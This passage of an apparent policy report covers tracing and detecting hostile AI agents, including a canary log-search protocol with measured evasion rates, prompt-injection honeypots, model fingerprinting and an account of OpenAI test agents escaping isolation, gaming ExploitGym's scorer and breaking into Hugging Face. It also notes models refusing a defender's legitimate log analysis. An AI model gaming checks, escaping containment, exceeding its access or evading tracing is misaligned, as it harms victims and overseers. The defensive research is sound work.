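Chan and colleagues recommend requiring IDs only where an agent could do a lot of damage, for example when it moves large sums or contacts people. They would limit what an agent without an ID can do rather than ban it. Such limits could seriously hinder a scammer who needs hundreds of telephone lines, but they would have done much less against the hacking agents documented so far, which did not need their victims to accept them as customers.

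A rule for agents also works only if the service can tell when it is dealing with one. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs from visitors who fail a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, but they acknowledge that software is getting better at passing these tests. A missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is an agent either, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign their requests.

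Loosemore proposes safeguards on important actions, whoever performs them, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation and a way to undo the result. These would protect a customer whose login an agent has stolen. They are much weaker when an agent deceives the customer by phone, because the customer will probably confirm the payment.

A hostile operator can also steal a trusted identity. The Web Bot Auth draft has no way to revoke a stolen private key. The key's owner can only remove the matching public key from the published list, and websites don't get the change until they next refresh their copies, which can take 24 hours in the draft's example. Stealing a customer's account on a platform that signs requests may be even easier, because the platform would then sign the thief's requests. Chan and colleagues worry that the person whose ID was stolen may lack the expertise to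 show that the system failed, and they don't want investigators to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

As more services demand an identity, people can do less anonymously. Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted automated traffic, says a system can have only two of the three properties "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". The open web is decentralised and anonymous but not accountable, so a blocked visitor can return as somebody new. Cloudflare fears that websites will respond by requiring an account to read anything.

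Some engineers are trying to keep part of that anonymity. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system in which an operator registers with an organisation that vets applicants and issues credentials. The agent can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential from that organisation without revealing which credential it holds. The website can limit the number of requests per credential, but it can't ban a particular agent or check its past behaviour, because it can't recognise the agent on a second visit. If registration is cheap, an operator can also collect many credentials. Request limits would hinder somebody sending a million scam messages, but an agent that needs to break into one company could easily stay below them.

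Cloudflare adds that a system for proving good behaviour could later be extended to require proof of other things, such as owning an approved device, which would exclude people with older ones. That risk seems hard to justify for ordinary browsing, since a hostile operator can avoid the system by posing as a person. Requiring IDs for large payments and bulk telephone lines makes more sense, since people already have little anonymity there.

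### The attribution gap

An operator who never registers an agent still leaves evidence, but different organisations hold different parts of it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the attribution gap. A scam victim has the messages, and the inference provider has a log of the same conversation, linked to an account. But the victim doesn't know which provider to ask, and the provider doesn't know which session to look at. For example, when an agent broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company couldn't tell from the attack traffic that it had come from an OpenAI test. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged.

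Human attackers also scatter their evidence, and Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases. They worry about volume, because one operator can run many agents at once and each investigation needs its own records and permissions. They compare this with the cataloguing of software flaws, where reports of new flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and NIST's backlog kept growing even though the agency processed a record number. Criminal cases differ in many ways, but the comparison shows how machine-speed activity could overwhelm an office that works through cases by hand.

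### How the canary protocol works

Chocron and colleagues propose a shortcut that uses signals called canaries. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants canaries where the agent will read them, and the inference provider searches its logs for them.

Suppose an agent is running a romance scam and a victim has reported it. The authority takes over the victim's side of the conversation. It lists n signals that suit such a conversation, secretly picks k of them at random, and writes replies that contain all k. The agent has to read the replies to continue the scam, so its software passes them to the model, and the provider logs them.

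The authority notes the time and sends each participating provider the k signals, a short period around that time, and a threshold, m. Each provider checks every session active in that period and lists those with at least m of the k signals. m can be lower than k because some signals may get lost. The provider can then investigate the account and suspend it, or give its details to the authority through the proper legal process. The authority doesn't see the contents of unrelated sessions.

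Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to guess where they will go next. If an agent is working through the computers on a network one by one, the authority can plant signals on a computer it hasn't reached yet and install software there to record when the agent reads them. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.

### Why exact strings fail

The simplest canary is a distinctive string of characters, such as an invented order number, that a provider can find with an ordinary text search. This works very well if the operator isn't trying to avoid it. In tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they planted in conversations and every random identifier they planted in a server's responses. Placement mattered more on web pages, because software often strips a page down before passing it to the model.

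A hostile operator controls the software between the outside world and the model. If that software rewords everything that comes in, the canary string disappears and a search for it finds nothing, even if the operator doesn't know which string was the canary.

For hostile operators, Chocron and colleagues use signals that depend on the text's meaning, style or structure, because these often survive rewording. Their 30 signals for conversations include giving needlessly precise figures, raising an objection only to dismiss it, and carrying one analogy through a whole explanation. The provider detects them with a small classifier that examines either the text or the model's internal activity while reading it. Each signal is too common to identify anyone by itself, but an unrelated session is unlikely to contain most of the same secretly selected signals during the same short period.

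An operator can try to remove the signals, but the agent may need the information that carries them. For example, one signal is that a website belongs to a charity. Software that disguises this also misleads the agent about the site it is attacking. The operator may know the full list of possible signals but not which ones the authority picked, and so has to suppress many of them to be confident of removing enough of those picked. To avoid giving the selection away, Chocron and colleagues checked how often each possible signal appeared in 500 ordinary items and dropped the rarest and most common.

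The argument about useful information is weaker for conversations than for web pages, because a scammer's agent needs to know what the victim said but usually doesn't need to know the victim's style, such as a fondness for analogies.

### A worked example

Suppose the list has n = 30 signals, the authority plants k = 9 of them, and the provider looks for sessions with at least m = 6. Assume that each signal occurs by chance in 10% of unrelated sessions and that the signals occur independently. The probability that an unrelated session matches is then

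P = Σ (from i = 6 to 9) C(9, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.000064

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i signals from nine. Nearly all of this comes from sessions with exactly six, which contribute 84 × 0.000001 × 0.729, or about 0.000061. A provider with 100,000 unrelated sessions in the period would find about six false candidates.

To be certain of avoiding a match, the operator must suppress n − m + 1 = 25 of the 30 signals, leaving the provider only five to find. But a criminal may accept some risk of a match, and the search also fails whenever the operator happens to suppress k − m + 1 = 4 of the nine signals the authority chose. The table shows how likely this is if the operator suppresses a fixed set of signals without knowing the authority's choice, the suppression works perfectly, and the provider detects every remaining signal.

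| Signals suppressed, out of 30 | Chance that the search fails |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 25 | 100% |

An operator who suppressed half the list would therefore usually escape a match. If the provider lowered the threshold to three, the same operator would escape only about 5% of the time, but about 5% of unrelated sessions would also match. That would produce about 5,300 false candidates in 100,000 sessions instead of six.

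The example assumes that signals occur independently, which makes false matches look rarer than they are. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine signals in conversations and required six, 0.20% of unrelated conversations matched, about 30 times the calculated rate. At that rate, 100,000 unrelated sessions would produce 200 false candidates. Signals probably tend to occur together, since someone who gives precise figures may well give precise times too. The example's 10% rate is also only an illustration.

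### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they had a small language model generate 200,000 exchanges of 12 messages each and rewrite some of the messages to include the signals. For the web, they planted signals in 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 others. In the third setting, an agent tried to break into 15 purpose-built practice websites, each containing a hidden string that proved success. The web and break-in tests shared a list of 28 signals, mostly about what kind of site a page belonged to.

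They then tried two kinds of evasion. In general rewording, a model rewrote incoming text without the list of signals. In targeted rewriting, it had the list and tried to change every signal it found. The table gives the results with five planted signals.

| Setting | Threshold | Found without evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions that matched |
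|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Practice break-ins | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording, which removes exact strings, had little effect on detection on web pages and in break-ins. Targeted rewriting also had little effect on web pages, because a page repeats its purpose in menus, headings and text. But one in ten unrelated pages also matched, which would make the method useless on a busy service. Requiring all five signals reduced these false matches to 2.0%, but it also lowered the share of marked pages found to 86.3%.

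Targeted rewriting hid about four in five marked sessions in conversations, the setting closest to fraud. Planting nine signals helped if the provider required only a few of them to identify a conversation. Under targeted rewriting, the provider still found 92% of marked conversations when it required two signals, but only 47% when it required four. In the worked example, it requires six. That rule found 79.0% of marked conversations without evasion, and it must find fewer than 47% under targeted rewriting, because a stricter threshold can only find fewer.

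The evasion had drawbacks. With nine signals planted, targeted rewriting made messages about twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. A scammer will find it harder to keep a victim's trust if the agent's messages leave out the victim's bank or the amount they agreed on. In the practice break-ins, the agent solved 46% of the challenges on unmodified pages. With six signals planted, it solved 39% without rewriting and 17% with targeted rewriting, and with seven signals it solved 31% and 9%. With five signals, however, the agent did slightly better with targeted rewriting than without it, in a test of only 28 sessions, so the individual percentages aren't very reliable.

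An operator who also knows k and m can try to discard any incoming material that might trigger a match. At strict thresholds, this meant discarding 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of break-in sessions. A scammer would have to start about six conversations to keep one. Agents can start conversations with little effort, so this might not stop a mass fraud, but an intruder targeting one company can't easily replace the pages it discards.

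These results show that the idea can work in a laboratory. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for break-ins comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and break-in sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. A test on a real provider's logs would be much more informative, especially about how many customers the search wrongly flags.

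### Agents that the protocol cannot reach

The protocol's main limit is that it can't trace self-hosted agents, because no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues put such agents outside their scope, so the protocol could not have traced the abliterated models that did almost all of BOSSAI's attacking. It also can't trace an agent if its host keeps no prompts.

They argue that most capable agents still depend on hosted models, even when the operator is hostile. Besides the GTG-1002 campaign, they cite a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. The protocol also covers open-weight models that an inference provider runs for its customers. It could technically cover Knaithe's agent, which used DeepSeek's own service, but only if DeepSeek agreed to search its logs for the authority making the request. If the operator used a stolen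 API key, the search would identify only the key's owner, though the provider could then cancel the key.

Tracing also gives hostile operators another reason to run their own models. For now, it is most promising against people who want the best available model and make little effort to hide, a group that probably includes many fraudsters.

### Who else a log search would expose

To find one session, a provider must examine every session in the chosen period, and nearly all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the provider, limit requests to authorised parties and record them for auditors. They also want somebody to review the result before anyone acts on it. That review is essential because, at the measured false-match rate of 0.20%, a search of 100,000 sessions would flag about 200 innocent accounts and at most a few guilty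 ones. A second search with newly chosen signals could shorten the list, but a person whose natural style matched the first time may well match again.

The protocol could also identify people who are not suspected of any crime. A government could plant signals on an opposition website and ask providers which customers' AI assistants had read it. Chocron and colleagues rely on the provider to reject requests without a legitimate basis, but a request contains only a list of signals, a period and a threshold, so the provider could not recognise the abuse without knowing where and why the authority planted the signals. Requiring a court to approve each search would be slower, but someone other than the authority and the provider would then judge whether the search was legitimate.

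The logs are a risk, since thieves could steal them and governments could demand them for other purposes. Chan and colleagues make the same point about databases that connect agent IDs to users. The canary protocol doesn't require keeping logs for long, because the authority plants its signals after the victim complains. The provider needs to keep only recent sessions and could delete them once the authority has had time to ask.

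### Tracing an agent without a provider

A self-hosted agent still has to reach its victims through services that keep records. Its messages come from an account or telephone line, and its attacks come from an internet address. A court order may reveal the name of the customer behind any of these, and identity checks on cloud customers would help if the operator had rented the server honestly. Chocron and colleagues describe investigators combining such records with payment trails to identify a person. This doesn't require the model developer's cooperation, and it works the same way whether or not the attacker used an agent.

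Each kind of record can also fail to identify the operator. An IP address may belong to someone whose computer the attacker took over, and a bulletproof host will probably ignore a request for customer records. The Bitcoin address in JADEPUFFER's ransom note may belong to someone unconnected to the attack.

Payment trails are most useful when the crime needs buyers. In the Taiwanese ambulance case, investigators reached the alleged hackers through the funeral trade, so it hardly mattered which AI model the suspects used. An operator who wants to harass somebody, spy for a government or destroy data has no customers the police can trace. Investigators then have to rely on the operator's technical mistakes, such as the file server that knaithe's agent opened to the internet.

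## Can targets and other defenders detect hostile agents in time?

An agent has to act on somebody else's systems, and the owner of those systems can watch what it does there even if investigators never find its operator. The owner needs no help from an inference provider or the model's developer, so monitoring also works against self-hosted agents. But the owner still has to stop the agent before it does serious damage.

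### Decoys that catch agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and has no legitimate users, so almost every visitor is an attacker or an attacker's software. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoys that Palisade Research built to pick out AI agents among these visitors. The decoys imitated servers that administrators log in to remotely. Palisade ran them at 10 internet addresses in several countries, gave some sensitive-sounding names, and made them easy to find on search engines that hackers use.

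The researchers planted prompt injections in the login message, in some files and in the output of common commands. An ordinary attack program runs a fixed script and ignores them, but a language model reads them and may obey. One injection described a secret command that visitors could use only by naming the first US president. If a visitor complied, the researchers used another injection to ask about its original instructions.

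A curious person might also follow the injected instructions, so the researchers timed the replies. In their own tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary attack bots were just as fast as the agents, so speed alone can't identify an AI agent. The project therefore counts a visitor as a potential AI agent if it follows an injection, and as a confirmed one if it also responds quickly.

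Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* describes decoys that recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents in about three months. One of the eight often took more than 10 seconds between commands and was probably a person. By December 2025, its dashboard showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or less than one potential agent per million interactions.

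We can probably learn little from these figures about the agents that matter most. Servers like these mainly attract programs that try common passwords everywhere, and an operator who pays to run a capable model has better uses for it than attacking them. Reworr and Volkov would also have counted any agent that ignored the injections as an ordinary bot. They acknowledge that they saw only a limited subset of attacks. They give no error rate, which they could not have measured on live traffic without knowing how many agents it contained.

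Agents are also hard to detect because they are rare. Suppose one visitor in a million is an agent, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of other visitors. Among 8 million visitors, it would find about seven agents and raise about 8,000 false alarms. So a useful test must be one that ordinary attack programs almost never pass.

### Traps that identify the model

Prompt injections will catch fewer agents as developers train models to resist them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that don't rely on them. Each is a working service that requires information before it releases something an attacker would want. One offers keys and passwords for substations, but the agent first has to name its model and write some text. If the name looks valid, the defender's software accepts it. Otherwise, a classifier compares the text with samples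 from known models, whose writing differs in wording, organisation and the details included.

Defenders can also use the decoys to identify the agent framework. For example, some frameworks hide passwords from the model, and frameworks differ in how long they let a command run. Both differences affect the requests the decoy receives next.

Pasquini and colleagues rate each request for information, g, by how well the answers separate one kind of agent from another:

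δ(g) = average, over pairs of different agents A and B, of TV(g(A), g(B))

Here g(A) is the set of answers agent A might give, with the probability of each. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose model A fills in a field formally 90% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time. The distance is then ½ × (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7. A defender who considered both models equally likely could identify the right one from a single answer 85% of the time.

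With 15 candidate models, the method chose the right one 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys. In a separate test with four frameworks, it was right 92% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the models' writing still helped identify them. In these laboratory tests, every visitor was an agent and the right answer was on the list, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate for live traffic, which also contains people, scripts and unfamiliar models.

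A victim who can tell which model attacked them knows which companies to ask for a canary search, which helps with the attribution gap. If the model is open-weight, they know there may be no provider to ask. Knowing the model doesn't reveal the operator, though, since thousands of people may use the same one.

Agents can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time without that list. More convincing decoys may help, because an agent that spends hours attacking an imaginary company costs its operator money and harms nobody. In *Honeyval* (2026), a language model makes up an imaginary web service's replies, and the attacking agents can leave if they suspect a trap. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes luring attacking agents into an isolated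 "shadow".

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed record of a real target facing many capable agents comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but Hugging Face had no way of knowing that while it was happening.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work. It had also tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They used an internal server for software packages as a message board and then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

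Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with Hugging Face's, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

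| Time in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet and take over an outside cloud workspace as a base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that it found in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents get internal data from a Hugging Face machine |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
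| 12 July | Agents have administrator access to several clusters and copy private data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action follows Hugging Face's decision to cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
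| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator control of several clusters, which are groups of machines managed by the same software. They exploited flaws that neither company had known about, but ordinary mistakes helped them too. According to noze, a configuration error gave one shared internal account administrator rights across several clusters.

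According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test. They also copied four private code repositories. The agents' narrow goal probably limited the damage more than the defences did. They had permission to change Hugging Face's source code, and one opened a draft change that nobody merged. A hostile operator with the same access might have tried to plant harmful code in software that other companies download.

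### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with detecting the attack. The company uses language models to sort security alerts, and a connection between several alerts revealed the break-in. According to noze, the later timeline shows that several security tools had produced warnings, but the company underrated their severity, so nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the software connected the alerts late.

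The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert. But 46 hours, mostly over a weekend, passed between the agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine and their last recorded action. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The agents' many attempts made them easier to notice but also hid the path that worked. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, 7,677 of them on 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds, a pace no human intruder keeps up for a whole day. But most of the attempts failed, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the company told customers the successful path was "hidden inside the noise". Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules watch for the kinds of behaviour involved. Even if they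 do, Hugging Face had warnings too, and its main problem was deciding which ones mattered.

OpenAI had even more information and also missed the early signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced this to agents taking ExploitGym and found the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. It closed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but it still underestimated what the agents could do, and they were back on the internet the next day.

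### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model went through the attack log, rebuilt the timeline and listed the passwords and keys that the attackers had touched, which took hours instead of days. The attackers had scrambled much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. With the model's help, the company worked out how the traffic was scrambled and recovered the rest. Because it ran the model itself, it also didn't have to send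 stolen passwords to another business.

Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises others to have a capable model ready before an attack. A provider could also reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic's verification programme does. But a company that applies on the day of an attack may get its answer after the agents have finished.

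### How the source came to light

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it or who was running the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to look more closely at its agents. It found that they had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside service. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack through its own request for help, a moment Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

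A hostile operator would not have made that call. Hugging Face would still have had the logs it recovered from the agents' outside base, and it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The server address might eventually have led to OpenAI, but a careful criminal wouldn't leave one. Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis, and for a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that such a model was responsible.

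The logs were also poor evidence of the agents' motives. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A target that can't see the agents' reasoning will find it even harder to tell an accident from an attack.

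### How much a slow response costs

Agents recover quickly from setbacks. JADEPUFFER's agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, and GTG-20006's agents rebuilt their malware whenever security products recognised it. If a person has to read each alert before defenders respond, the agents may already have changed their approach.

A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (s) and a 1% chance of causing an alert that the defender will act on (d). Let N be the number of further attempts that the agents make before the defender cuts them off. The chance that they succeed is

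P = s/(s + d) + d/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

The term s/(s + d) is the chance that they succeed before any alert, and the rest is the chance that they succeed while the defender is still reacting. The table assumes 7,677 attempts a day, to match the busiest day at Hugging Face.

| Time from alert to cut-off | Further attempts | Chance that the agents succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% |
| 5 minutes | 27 | 12% |
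| 1 hour | 320 | 34% |
| 8 hours | 2,559 | 93% |
| 24 hours | 7,677 | Over 99.9% |

If defenders respond instantly, working faster doesn't help the agents, because the alerts come faster too. The agents almost always succeed when the response is delayed overnight. The two probabilities are invented. Real agents also learn from their failures, so delays would help them even more.

Software can respond within seconds, but it will sometimes be wrong. If a hospital's security system shuts down the network at every alert, an attacker can close the hospital just by setting one off. Automation therefore works best for steps that staff can easily reverse, such as suspending one password or isolating one machine.

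Defenders can also use AI before an attack. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually use their own agents to attack their systems, to find new gaps before outsiders do. The flaws its test agents discovered led to repairs, and Willison notes that an update to the package server listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. But repairs only help those who install them, and on 19 July agents took control of one of OpenAI's own machines through a recently published Linux flaw that the machine still had.

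### Sharing the signs of an attack

Victims can share indicators of an attack with one another, as AI providers do, but indicators such as internet addresses and malware names are less useful against agents that can change both within hours. The agents that attacked Hugging Face never set up a server of their own and, according to noze, sent their instructions through ordinary public services, including more than a hundred addresses that they used once each. Blocking those services would have inconvenienced many honest users.

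A shared account name, a server address and two matching credentials were more useful, because they were enough for two companies to connect their investigations within a day. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* later analysed more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories, which gives other defenders evidence to compare with their own logs.

Outsiders also use such traces to look for agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who search for odd names and repeated phrases that agents leave behind. One of them, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave published data to his own agent and within hours was sharing sites that the original researchers hadn't mentioned. The group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry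 class. Most of the finds are only a few posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. A hostile operator could also copy a published name or phrase to shift blame to someone else.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage when a target has ordinary weaknesses and nobody is watching it. The South Korean break-ins sped up sharply once the alleged leader adopted agents. Hugging Face similarly wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison, that fast attacks make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". But these cases don't show the overall balance between attackers and defenders, because attacks that failed quietly are much less likely to become public.

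Hugging Face gained a lot from using AI in its defense. It had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, machines to run it on and logs to feed it. A small clinic has none of these, and often has nobody to call outside working hours. The same software could help the clinic, but only if someone else operates it.

Small organisations will probably get most of their protection from suppliers. If a company that makes booking software for clinics uses AI to find a flaw and installs the repair automatically, every clinic using the software benefits without doing anything. An agent that breaks into the supplier may reach all of its customers, but relying on suppliers is still more realistic than expecting each clinic to defend itself.

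Basic precautions also remain worthwhile. A login requirement stopped knaithe's agent, while weak passwords let agents into Taiwan's government systems. But such precautions would at best delay a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

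### Fraud, harassment and propaganda

Detection is harder when the target is a person. Nobody has a good reason to log in to a honeypot, but real people use dating sites and social networks, and a false alarm there locks out or silences a real user. Palisade's decoys covered only remote logins, but Reworr and Volkov hoped to extend them to email and social media, where the decoys might catch phishing agents and spambots.

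Platforms could use some of the same clues as companies under attack. Pasquini and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished text from five AI vendors with 97% accuracy, and a study that used an agent's actions and their timing on a website to identify which of 14 models was browsing. Both experiments distinguished between models, so they don't show how often a platform would mistake a person for an agent. Identifying a model also doesn't show that its user means harm, because many honest people let a model write their posts.

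Coordination between accounts is often a better sign of a hostile agent than the text they post. Willison describes a paper in which an agent promoted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The agent replied from one account, then timed a comment from a second to appear a few minutes later so that it would look independent. The second account said it had checked the code and found no malware, and the first thanked it. A reader would see two people agreeing, but GitHub can see when both accounts joined, where they connect from and how often they appear together. A person eventually warned others in public.

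How much time defenders have depends on the crime. A platform that removes a network of propaganda accounts after a week may still prevent most of the harm, but a fraud can be over in one phone call. The most dependable protection against fraud is a delay on unusual payments, which works whether the caller is a person or an agent and gives the victim time to check with someone else. A canary search may later identify the account behind the scam, but by then the scammer has usually moved the money.

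Harassment may be the hardest of the three to catch in time, because each message does harm as soon as the victim reads it. An agent can write every message differently and open a new account whenever the victim blocks one. Each message may also look harmless to a moderator who doesn't know the victim's history. Limits on messages from strangers would help without proof that an agent was involved, but they would also make it harder to contact people for good reasons.

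### Can society absorb the harm?

Because operators can switch models and companies, some people conclude that the only lasting defence is a society that can withstand attacks and recover from them, whichever model the attacker uses. Hugging Face's recovery shows the appeal of this view. Within days, the company replaced its passwords, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the flaws, without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

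But recovery can't undo all damage. A bank can refund a customer, and a company with good backups can restore its data. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again or bring back a patient who died because an ambulance didn't come.

Biological attacks are the most serious exception. The attack on Hugging Face stopped when the company cut its network connection, but a disease would keep spreading after its maker had been arrested. If infections double every three days, each original case will have become about five after one week and 128 after three. Health services would save many lives by noticing the outbreak sooner, but they couldn't undo the infections that had already happened.

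People who favour resilience can reply that it includes preparation. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines faster, and companies that make synthetic DNA can check what their customers order. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth paying for even if no hostile operator ever tries to make a biological weapon. But they take years, and models that can help make such weapons may arrive sooner.

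Resilience is probably the best long-term answer to hacking and most fraud, because defenders can learn from attacks they survive. Learning about engineered diseases this way isn't acceptable. Delaying the spread of AI help with making these diseases by even a year or two would be worth far more than a similar delay in hacking skills, because a country needs much longer to build up vaccine production than a company needs to change its passwords.

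## Would withholding the most capable open weights work, and at what cost?

The most direct way to delay the spread of a dangerous ability is to withhold the weights of models that have it. A developer can only do this before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Withholding would protect people only if nearly all leading developers did it, and it would keep useful models from many people who mean no harm.

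### What a developer can choose

A developer can publish a finished model's weights immediately, publish them later, reduce the model's dangerous abilities before publishing, or offer the model only as a service. A government can also restrict publication by law.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service from 16 July 2026 before publishing the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model after the service opened and announced their results on 23 July. This order is sensible, but the testers could not have stopped a Chinese company from releasing the weights if the results had been worse.

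According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. By Z.ai's count, its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is very little time to repair that many, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after release.

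Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to weaken the model before release. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This promise is weaker than it sounds. If the "absolute frontier" means the best model of any kind, Moonshot can release ever more dangerous open models without breaking the promise, as long as they trail the closed ones. If it means the best open model, Moonshot can release something more dangerous as soon as a less careful developer has done so.

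Offering a model only as a service lets the developer monitor customers, ban them and withdraw the model. Companies known for open weights sometimes withhold a model's weights too. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in July 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service.

### How far behind are open models?

Withholding weights matters most if closed models can do dangerous things that open ones can't yet do. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using a general index of AI ability. Let s be the best open model's score, and T(s) the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least s. On day t, the lag is

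L(t) = t − T(s)

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model is released. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates differ because they measure different abilities. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, gives separate figures for general ability and hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, so developers cannot see the questions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

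| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
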